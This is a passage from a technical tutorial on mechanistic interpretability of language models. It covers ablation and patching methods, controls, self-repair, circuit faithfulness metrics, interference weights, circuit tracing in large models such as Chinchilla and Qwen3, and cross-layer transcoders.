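Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the original prompt, 4 on the altered one and 3 on average over reference texts. Zero ablation lowers the activation by 5, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 1. The three tests can give different estimates of the neuron's importance because each replaces the original activation with a different value.

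Zero ablation also removes the part of the signal that is always present, which later components may rely on as a constant. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) similarly notes that if a head never writes a zero vector in normal use, setting its output to zero also pushes the later heads that read that output outside their normal range.

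Mean ablation removes what varies across the reference texts and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences with the same template, which preserved the information that a name comes next but not which name. The average can still be an unusual value. For example, if a gated neuron has an activation of 3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, its mean is 0, a value it may never take.

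Resample ablation uses a value the model actually produced, but its result depends heavily on the altered prompt. If the original and altered prompts share a piece of information, the test cannot detect the components that carry it. This can be useful. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* used only numbers as the altered inputs, which let it exclude two heads from the explanation.

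Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the choice of ablation method affects a circuit. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and the model fails. The connection belongs in the circuit only if we count working out the position as part of the task.

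The direction of patching also matters. The hypothetical trigram detector from the previous section fires only when its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.7 along each of two paths. Removing either path stops it from firing, so both look essential, but restoring only one in the altered run does not make it fire, so neither looks sufficient. If the threshold were 0.5, the detector would still fire with one path removed, and restoring one would be enough to make it fire. Running both tests distinguishes paths that work together from paths that can replace each other.

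### Controls

A change in the output is hard to interpret without knowing what a similar but irrelevant change would do. Four controls are useful:

- Random directions of equal length. Replace the change in the neuron's contribution with a random vector as long as the real one. In the sentiment study described earlier, random directions reversed almost no judgements. This is a fairly easy control to pass, because later components may barely read most random directions. The write direction of another active neuron in the same layer is a harder one.
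- Random heads from the same layers. Heads in different layers differ in how much damage their removal causes, so the comparison should match both the layer and the number of heads.
- Doses that the model itself uses. The size of the change should come from the difference between activations on real prompts. An effect that appears only at five times that size says little about normal use.
- Fresh prompts. A researcher who selects the strongest links on one set of prompts should measure them on another, because some links will look strong by chance.

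New prompts can also test whether a traced circuit is correct. The IOI circuit depends on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John, the wrong name, the error rate was only 0.4%, which rules out the added length as the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

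### Patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway

The natural-dose control does not catch every artificial effect. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces an activation's value along one direction v and leaves the rest alone. If p_A and p_B are the values along v on prompts A and B, the patched activation is

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching the activation along a direction v from one prompt to another can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on both prompts. This happens when v combines a direction that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output with one that can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

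Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant, so later components read only the second. Activation A is (1, 0) and activation B is (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). The second coordinate was 0 on both prompts and is now 1, so the output changes. Replacing all of B with A would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

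Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task with distributed alignment search, which uses gradients to learn a direction that has the intended effect when patched. The direction lay in the hidden activations of an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit, yet it seemed to encode the position of a name. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching it reduced the logit gap by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer scored −8% on the same scale. The edit is no larger than the natural difference between the two activations, so checking its size would not reveal the problem.

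Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They mainly object that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation. The test removes the part of v that cannot affect the next layer and checks whether patching along the rest still works.

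One toy network copies its input x using three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output comes entirely from the third unit. Patching the third unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly changes the output to 5. After the test removes part of the patched direction, the output is only 1.8, which makes the genuine explanation look like an illusion.

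In this network, rescaling the remaining direction to length 1 removes the objection, because patching along the rescaled direction gives 5 again. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who add that rescaling would strengthen the objection. The example still shows that the test depends on details that are easy to overlook.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP directions produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. This is compatible with a 46.7% fall in the logit gap, because the same name often still has the higher logit when the gap is smaller. The direction affects the logits, but this effect is poor evidence that the model normally stores the name's position there.

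When tracing a circuit, it is safest not to optimise a direction for its effect on the output. A neuron's write direction is fixed in advance, so it avoids this source of selection. If a learned direction is necessary, its separate parts should vary between real prompts and affect the output in the same way. Comparing the direction's effect with that of patching the whole component also helps, but a mismatch is not conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole component.

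### Other components can compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit gap fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the correct name. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, while the others had behaved differently before the ablation. Two heads that normally write against the correct name did so less after the ablation, and one of them began to write in its favor.

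Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model learned to tolerate missing components through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding by McGrath and colleagues from 2023, the hydra effect, in which another component takes over after an important head or layer is ablated. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

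We can measure self-repair by ablating the starting neuron twice, once with all later components frozen at their original values and once with them free to respond. If the correct token's logit falls by 1.0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, later components have compensated for 0.7 of the drop. The neuron matters in the intact model, even though removing it has little net effect. Near-duplicate neurons can also hide an effect, but they don't need to respond to the ablation because they were already active.

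Path patching prevents self-repair between the sender and receiver by freezing the other heads between them. After the receiver, however, the model runs normally and can compensate for the patch, so it helps to record the change in the receiving head's attention or output as well as the change in the logits.

### Effects through the final normalisation

Entropy neurons change the model's confidence while barely changing any logit directly. Neuron 945 in GPT-2 medium does this by increasing the norm of the residual stream before the final normalisation.

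Leaving out the mean subtraction and learned scaling factors, the gap between two tokens' logits is

(difference between their unembedding rows) · x / σ,

where x is the final residual stream and σ is its standard deviation. If the dot product is 8 and σ is 2, the gap is 4. Now suppose a neuron writes perpendicular to both unembedding rows and raises σ to 4. The dot product is still 8, but the gap falls to 2. With only these two tokens to choose from, the probability of the preferred one drops from 98% to 88%.

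Intervening on the neuron has no measured effect if the test holds the normalisation scale σ at its original value, but a large one if the test recomputes σ. Running both tests shows how much of the effect passes through the normalisation. Accuracy does not reveal the effect, because the model still ranks the same token first. The random-direction control can also mislead, because another vector of the same length may increase σ by about as much. That result would show that the effect depends on the length of the vector the neuron writes, not that the neuron is irrelevant.

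### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Testing a whole circuit raises further questions. Wang and colleagues used three criteria for the 26 heads in their IOI circuit.

The first is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. The full model had an average logit gap of 3.56, and the circuit reproduced 87% of it.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same components. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one. A circuit containing just the first is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both would disable the circuit and leave the full model working. If F is the average logit gap, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of components in C, the incompleteness score is

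|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

which should be small for every choice of K.

Minimality means that every component in the circuit is needed. For each component v, there should be some set K such that removing v in addition to K noticeably changes the circuit's performance.

The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the logit gap by only about 1% of its original size. The circuit also looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging set, they found one with an incompleteness score of 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit gap. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, closer than the 26-head circuit, yet was easier to prove incomplete. Choosing between circuits by faithfulness alone could therefore lead researchers to pick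 the worse explanation.

The score of 87% also depends on how one measures it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
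- Ablating heads at every token position, instead of only at the positions outside the circuit, lowered the scores.
- Using more reference sentences to calculate the mean raised the scores.

The percentage of the full model's logit gap that a circuit recovers depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 2 and 1.5. Dividing the average gaps gives 70%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of difference in the IOI data, along with wide variation between prompts. An average near 100% can therefore hide a circuit whose logit gap is far too small on some prompts and too large on others.

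A comparison of seven earlier circuit studies found that no two used the same method. A faithfulness score is meaningful only together with the ablation, prompts and metric that produced it, so scores from different studies are usually not comparable. The distribution of scores over individual prompts is also more informative than the average.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can pass these tests even if the model uses its components for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore ask whether the same components recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether ablating them harms that task more than others (specificity).

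They studied five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons and measured the effect of ablation on 200 separate examples.

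Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five circuits.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
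| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific. In most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, so the circuits pass an ordinary control. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits found with EAP-IG all shared 17 components, including 14 MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attends mainly to the beginning-of-text token. Addition was a partial exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

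Neuron circuits were specific except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. They were not consistent, because reuse across examples was low. A neuron with a high score on one example may not have one on the next, even when the task is the same.

The reuse figure understates how useful a small group of neurons might be. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so the top 10% contains at least 22,900. The same 200 neurons could be important in every example and still make up less than 1% of each circuit. Low reuse is therefore compatible with the circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

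The main results held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The scoring method mattered more. On the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared 23% of their combined heads and MLP layers, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Finding a component with two different methods is therefore better evidence for it than finding it twice with the same method.

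### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Chen and colleagues ask whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They search, mostly in GPT-2, for "sheaves", their term for sets of connections that can perform a task when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they search again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

On IOI, this produced two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the correct name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Across the other benchmarks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and each sheaf had an accuracy above 91%. In 20 searches on IOI, only 11 connections appeared every time.

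They also found a sheaf of three connections with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing any one of these connections from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

The three-connection sheaf shows why a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence about the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 10 normally suppresses the names it attends to. In the sheaf, its query and key receive no input, so it probably attends about equally to every position. John appears twice and Mary once, so the head would suppress "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If so, the sheaf gets the right answer from how often each name appears, without the selective attention the full model uses.

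Chen and colleagues argue that alternative sheaves are active in normal operation, rather than backups that appear after an ablation. Their experiments only partly support this. When they removed only the first sheaf, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

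The number of possible circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they must reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to produce the right name. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, gave more similar circuits with resample ablation than with zero ablation. Stricter tests therefore rule out some alternatives, but in these experiments they did not leave only one circuit.

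## Why tracing is harder in large models

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with at most a few billion parameters, and many come from GPT-2 small. That model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. A neuron can connect directly to any head in a later layer, so a first-layer neuron has 132 possible targets and a last-layer neuron has none. Across all 36,864 neurons, the number of pairs is

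3,072 × 12 × (11 + 10 + … + 0) ≈ 2.4 million.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. Each neuron can affect any head in a later layer, so its 458,752 neurons form about 228 million neuron-head pairs, roughly 94 times as many as in GPT-2 small.

This growth matters less than it seems because each direct effect takes only a few multiplications, and a researcher who has already chosen a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has at most 992 later heads to check. Accidental overlaps between directions are also smaller in a wider residual stream. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

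Connections are harder to interpret in large models. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, two components may have a large virtual weight between them that never matters on real text, and many components may share a function so that no single one matters much. These problems occur in small models too, and some have been studied only there.

### Neurons with several roles and connections with no effect

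A polysemantic neuron fires on unrelated kinds of input, such as French text and chemical formulas. It adds the same write direction, w_out, in both cases, so a forward trace from w_out finds both the components that use it for French and those that use it for chemistry. Researchers can restrict the trace to French text, but the resulting circuit describes only part of what the neuron does.

Superposition also affects the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies small networks whose task is to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. In one arrangement, five features share two dimensions, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for each of its two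 neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so the weights between different features would be 0.

If only one feature is active, a bias of −0.31 cancels the small positive values and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so the output is 0.69 for the correct feature and 0 for the rest. The weights of −0.81 have no effect in this case, although they are almost as large as the useful ones. If two features joined by such a weight are active together, the weight is harmful, because each feature receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12 and ReLU sets both to 0. Olah and colleagues call connections that are useless or harmful in this way interference weights.

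When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts, only the useful weights matched, not the interference weights. In a more complicated network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. Testing the weights directly would mean removing each connection and measuring the loss, but ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. The researchers describe these findings as very preliminary.

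*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the token before the final "E" is "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a mislabelled neuron or feature cannot explain the result.

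Turner and colleagues measured a connection's helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. They also estimated its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a).

Here a is the vector of what the connection adds to each logit, p is the vector of the model's token probabilities, and Var_p is the variance of a weighted by p. A connection that adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. One that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.026, or 58 times as much. The "utions" connection scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

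Removing the least effective 70% of the model's virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but the remaining circuit was still large because the analysis covers about 331 million virtual weights. Nearly half of a random sample of these weights had a positive average effect, although many of the effects were tiny. Large virtual weights can be misleading, but some reflect connections that help the model. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

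Large inputs can also cancel each other. One feature fires on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Someone who looked only at the direct weights might conclude that the feature detects position.

Turner and colleagues obtained these features by replacing the MLP's neurons with learned units, as *Circuit Tracing* does in an 18-layer model. They did not measure interference between neurons and heads, but a neuron's output passes through the same crowded residual stream. Their measures require too much compute to apply to every connection in a frontier model. It takes less compute to check first whether both ends of a connection are ever active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two ends of many connections between features were never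 active together across millions of tokens.

### An early test on Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard methods to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. The paper examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects. To answer, the model has to identify the right option and then produce its letter.

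The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not choose the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. It scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. In this family, researchers therefore had to study the circuit for choosing a letter in the large model.

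Lieberum and colleagues measured each component's direct contribution to the correct letter's logit relative to the other three, using six topics on which the model does well. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching these 45 components from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on the new answer. The heads fell into four groups, although the boundaries were not sharp:

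- "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the letter of the correct answer and copy it.
- "Uniform" heads attend roughly equally to all four letters.
- "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct.
- "Amplification" heads seem to strengthen information already present in the last few tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues traced backward from the correct letter heads and found another type of head, which they call content gatherers. The clearest example, head 18 in layer 24, attends to the text of the correct answer and moves information about it to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

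To see what the queries and keys contain, Lieberum and colleagues split each into its average and a deviation from that average:

q · k = (q_mean + q_dev) · (k_mean + k_dev).

Of the four terms this produces, only q_dev · k_dev held much information about which letter was correct. Reducing the deviations from 128 dimensions to the three along which they varied most kept 65% to 80% of the variance, and patching the resulting attention had the same effect as using all 128. The number of answer options explains part of this result, because four clusters of keys centred on their average span at most three dimensions. The result still shows that the heads do not need the remaining dimensions to choose between the letters A to D.

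Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item". This explanation still held when they changed the punctuation between the options or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, the low-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were closer to their averages. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did the task poorly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

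The heads appear to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The description "second item" would have fitted every prompt in the original test, and only testing with new labels showed that it was incomplete. In this early test, the methods for finding important components worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but interpreting the information those components carry was much harder.

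Some results also remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers reduce a logit that is already high. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single unit and recommended studying neurons or groups of neurons in future work. The study therefore shows little about whether a single neuron in Chinchilla would be a good starting point.

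### A circuit for learning labels from a prompt

The most complete recent example is Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompts list short sentences followed by arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence.

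The experiments used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. The performance measure was the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B unless stated otherwise.

The residual stream at each label token contains the label and the class of the preceding sentence, like an entry in a lookup table. Swapping the labels changed the answer mainly through the values that later heads read at these positions. Replacing a sentence with one of the opposite class changed the answer mainly through the keys. For the eight heads that read the label positions most selectively, patching the keys after this change moved the margin by −0.55 nats, while patching the values moved it by +0.10.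 Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

About 20 heads in the middle layers, called writer heads, attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the slot. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top 20 together account for between 64% and 92%. Removing six named writer heads had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the evidence for writer heads comes from the group as a whole.

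The writers all write along one direction for a given task. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added this direction to the slots by hand on tasks the model does not learn by itself. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same total amount over four layers raised it by 0.56 nats. They take this as a sign that each layer reads and reshapes what earlier layers wrote, which a single virtual weight from writer to reader would not capture.

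About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the prompt to slots whose class matches the new sentence, and copy the labels stored there. Removing 20 of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers barely changed it. The most important reader accounted for only 0.09 nats.

The readers usually retrieve a label only if some label in the prompt has appeared more than once. Gao and Gao found a "gate direction" at the end of the prompt that separates prompts with repeated labels from otherwise identical prompts without them. Adding this direction makes the readers attend less to the attention sink and more to the slots.

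Sixteen early heads that detect repeated tokens account for about half of the difference along the gate direction, and the source of the other half is unknown. When Gao and Gao removed the direction from the queries of 20 heads that read it, its effect on the answer fell by only a quarter to a third, so most of the effect reaches the answer in some other way.

Another 24 heads, called **brake heads**, write against the label that appeared most recently. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Brake heads reduce the model's bias towards whichever label came last, but on many prompts they also make the correct answer less likely.

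All three models have the same kinds of parts, but the importance of each part varies between models. The readers match information about the new sentence's class against the slots. In Qwen3-4B, two heads supply 40% of this information, while in the other two models it comes from many heads. The gate is weaker in Llama, which still gives a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

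### Why so many heads take part

No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so one head can change the margin by at most 0.4 nats, from 0.2 toward one label to 0.2 toward the other. Changing the new sentence to the opposite class moves the margin by 1.33 nats, which takes at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads account for half of the direct change and 46 for 80%.

Gao and Gao argue that the model uses many heads because each can write only a limited amount. This explains why the model needs more than one head, but not why it uses dozens. When they removed 17 of the 20 readers, the margin fell by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, so the other readers seem to carry information that these three lack. Gao and Gao do not explain why training spread the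 computation this way.

Another experiment tested how much of the answer passes through the readers by changing a sentence to the opposite class and copying only the outputs of 20 readers from the altered run into the original one. This moved the margin by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full change of 1.80. The readers accounted for about half of the change in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

Gao and Gao then followed the signal beyond the readers in Qwen by holding the inputs of later components fixed. About a quarter of it passed through attention heads in the last six layers, nearly 40% passed through the MLPs there, and the rest went straight to the logits. In Llama, the readers' signal did not need to pass through later components to reach the logits. The experiment treated each MLP layer as a whole, so it does not identify which neurons carry the signal in Qwen.

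### Describing a group of heads by a direction

Where no single head is necessary, Gao and Gao describe the group by the direction it reads or writes. For the readers, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average each reader's keys for the two classes and subtract one average from the other. Multiply the result by W_Qᵀ to get the direction in the residual stream that makes this reader prefer one class.
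2. Find the subspace that contains these directions for all the readers.
3. Measure what share of an earlier component's output, by squared length, lies in this subspace. Compare it with the share in random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions.

The share was 64% for the two heads whose output describes the new sentence's class, compared with 4% for a random subspace. This is strong evidence that the readers as a group can use what the two heads write, even though that output does not closely match what any one reader responds to. The same calculation could test whether a neuron's write direction affects a group of heads.

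The result for the gate was weaker. Only 10% to 11% of the gate direction lay in the corresponding subspace, compared with 3.3% by chance, and it aligned only slightly with individual heads. A search for large overlaps between pairs of components could easily miss this direction, even though adding it to the residual stream clearly changes what the readers attend to.

The direction replaces a long list of heads with something a researcher can measure and change. It does not show which heads use the signal on a particular prompt, and these can vary between prompts. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to the circuit. With arbitrary labels, many of these heads attended to the same slots but barely affected the answer.

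The final circuit has 189 heads, about a sixth of the model's heads. Gao and Gao kept these heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the end of the prompt with values from similar prompts. With symbol labels such as "foo", the margin rose from 0.55 to 1.44 nats. The selected heads are enough to retrieve the label, but they do not reproduce the intact model's confidence, because the test leaves out heads that oppose the answer. The rest of the model ran normally at earlier positions, so the test does not check how the slots form.

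### Predictions that failed

Gao and Gao recorded several predictions that turned out wrong. One concerned how a reader divides its attention. If n of the N slots match the new sentence, the attention on the matching slots should be

n × e^L / (n × e^L + (N − n) + R),

where L is how much higher a matching slot scores than a non-matching one, and R covers the attention sink and everything else. They fitted these constants on prompts with 12 examples. The formula then predicted attention well when each class had only one slot, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

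The formula failed on prompts with 18 examples. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 for the median error, but the errors were 0.15 and 0.13. With e^L = 2 and R = 50, the formula predicts that a head gives 0.18 of its attention to six matching slots out of 12 and 0.23 to nine out of 18. One Qwen reader that gave 0.18 to six matching slots gave only 0.19 to nine. Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching slots, so each slot gets less when there are more examples. The formula fitted the original prompts well but doesn't account for this limit.

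Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding up the individual heads' direct contributions was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing them together.

They also expected training on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more harm there. After brief training of this kind, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after similar training on prompts with few examples. The readers became about three times as important in both cases. The brakes counter the bias, but this experiment does not support the idea that the bias causes training to strengthen them.

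### Which problems grow with size

Gao and Gao repeated their search in four models from the Qwen3 family. They removed heads in the upper layers one at a time and counted those whose removal clearly changed the margin.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Largest reader's effect, as a share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
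| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |

The largest reader becomes less dominant as the model grows, which suggests that larger models spread the work across more heads. However, the number of readers increases only modestly, and more slowly than the number of heads. Readers make up 24% of the tested heads in the smallest model and 16% in the largest. The number of brakes falls between the 4B and 8B models, contrary to the researchers' expectation. These results come from one task and one family of models.

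The task may affect the difficulty of tracing as much as the model's size does. In Chinchilla, 45 components account for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. This is about the same as the 46 heads that account for 80% of the direct change in the much smaller Qwen3-4B, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, also found that a small part of a large model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its most likely predictions.

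There is less evidence about how interference changes with model size. Larger models have more possible interference weights, but Turner and colleagues measured the effects of these weights only in a tiny model. A larger model has more dimensions, which reduces accidental overlap between features, but it probably also represents more features, which increases overlap. Similarly, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows how two heads can jointly perform a function that neither performs alone, but only in an artificial one-layer model.

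Larger models have more indirect routes between components. Suppose a signal travels from a first-layer neuron to a last-layer head, and at each layer in between it can either pass through one head or skip the layer. GPT-2 small has 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, such routes. Llama 3.1 8B has 33³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴⁵, not counting routes through MLPs or different token positions. A researcher cannot list them all and has to discard weak links at each step. This can miss an effect spread across many weak routes, and self-repair can make a useful link look weak.

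Results from a smaller model may sometimes help researchers decide which positions to check first in a larger one. The five strongest readers are at the same layer and head positions in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and so are the five strongest brakes. Gao and Gao do not know why. This approach only works if the smaller model can already do the task, which Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter version could not.

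## Tracing with learned features, selected neurons and parameter components

A forward trace from a neuron with several unrelated roles mixes several circuits. To avoid this, some researchers train a second network whose units respond to fewer unrelated things, and trace through those units. Others use the model's own neurons but choose among them with better scores. Researchers can also start from a head's QK matrix, split the weight matrices into simpler pieces, or train a model from scratch so that its circuits stay small.

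Whatever unit a method uses, its traces have to pass through attention heads and usually leave some of the behaviour unexplained. The methods differ most in how they treat attention.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It has a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually call these units features because they hope each one represents a single property. We call them learned features to distinguish them from the properties themselves. Like a neuron, a learned feature has a read direction and a write direction.

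In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer:

activation = JumpReLU(w_enc · x),

where JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The feature then contributes to the reconstructed output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer, with a separate write direction for each:

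reconstructed output of MLP m = sum over all features in layers up to m of activation × w_dec(m).

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder has several write directions, which makes traces shorter. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, with one set of features per layer, produce a path of seven Copenhagen features that activate one another in turn. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in the first layer. The shorter trace is easier to follow, but it can hide real steps. The per-layer trace also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer trace leaves out.

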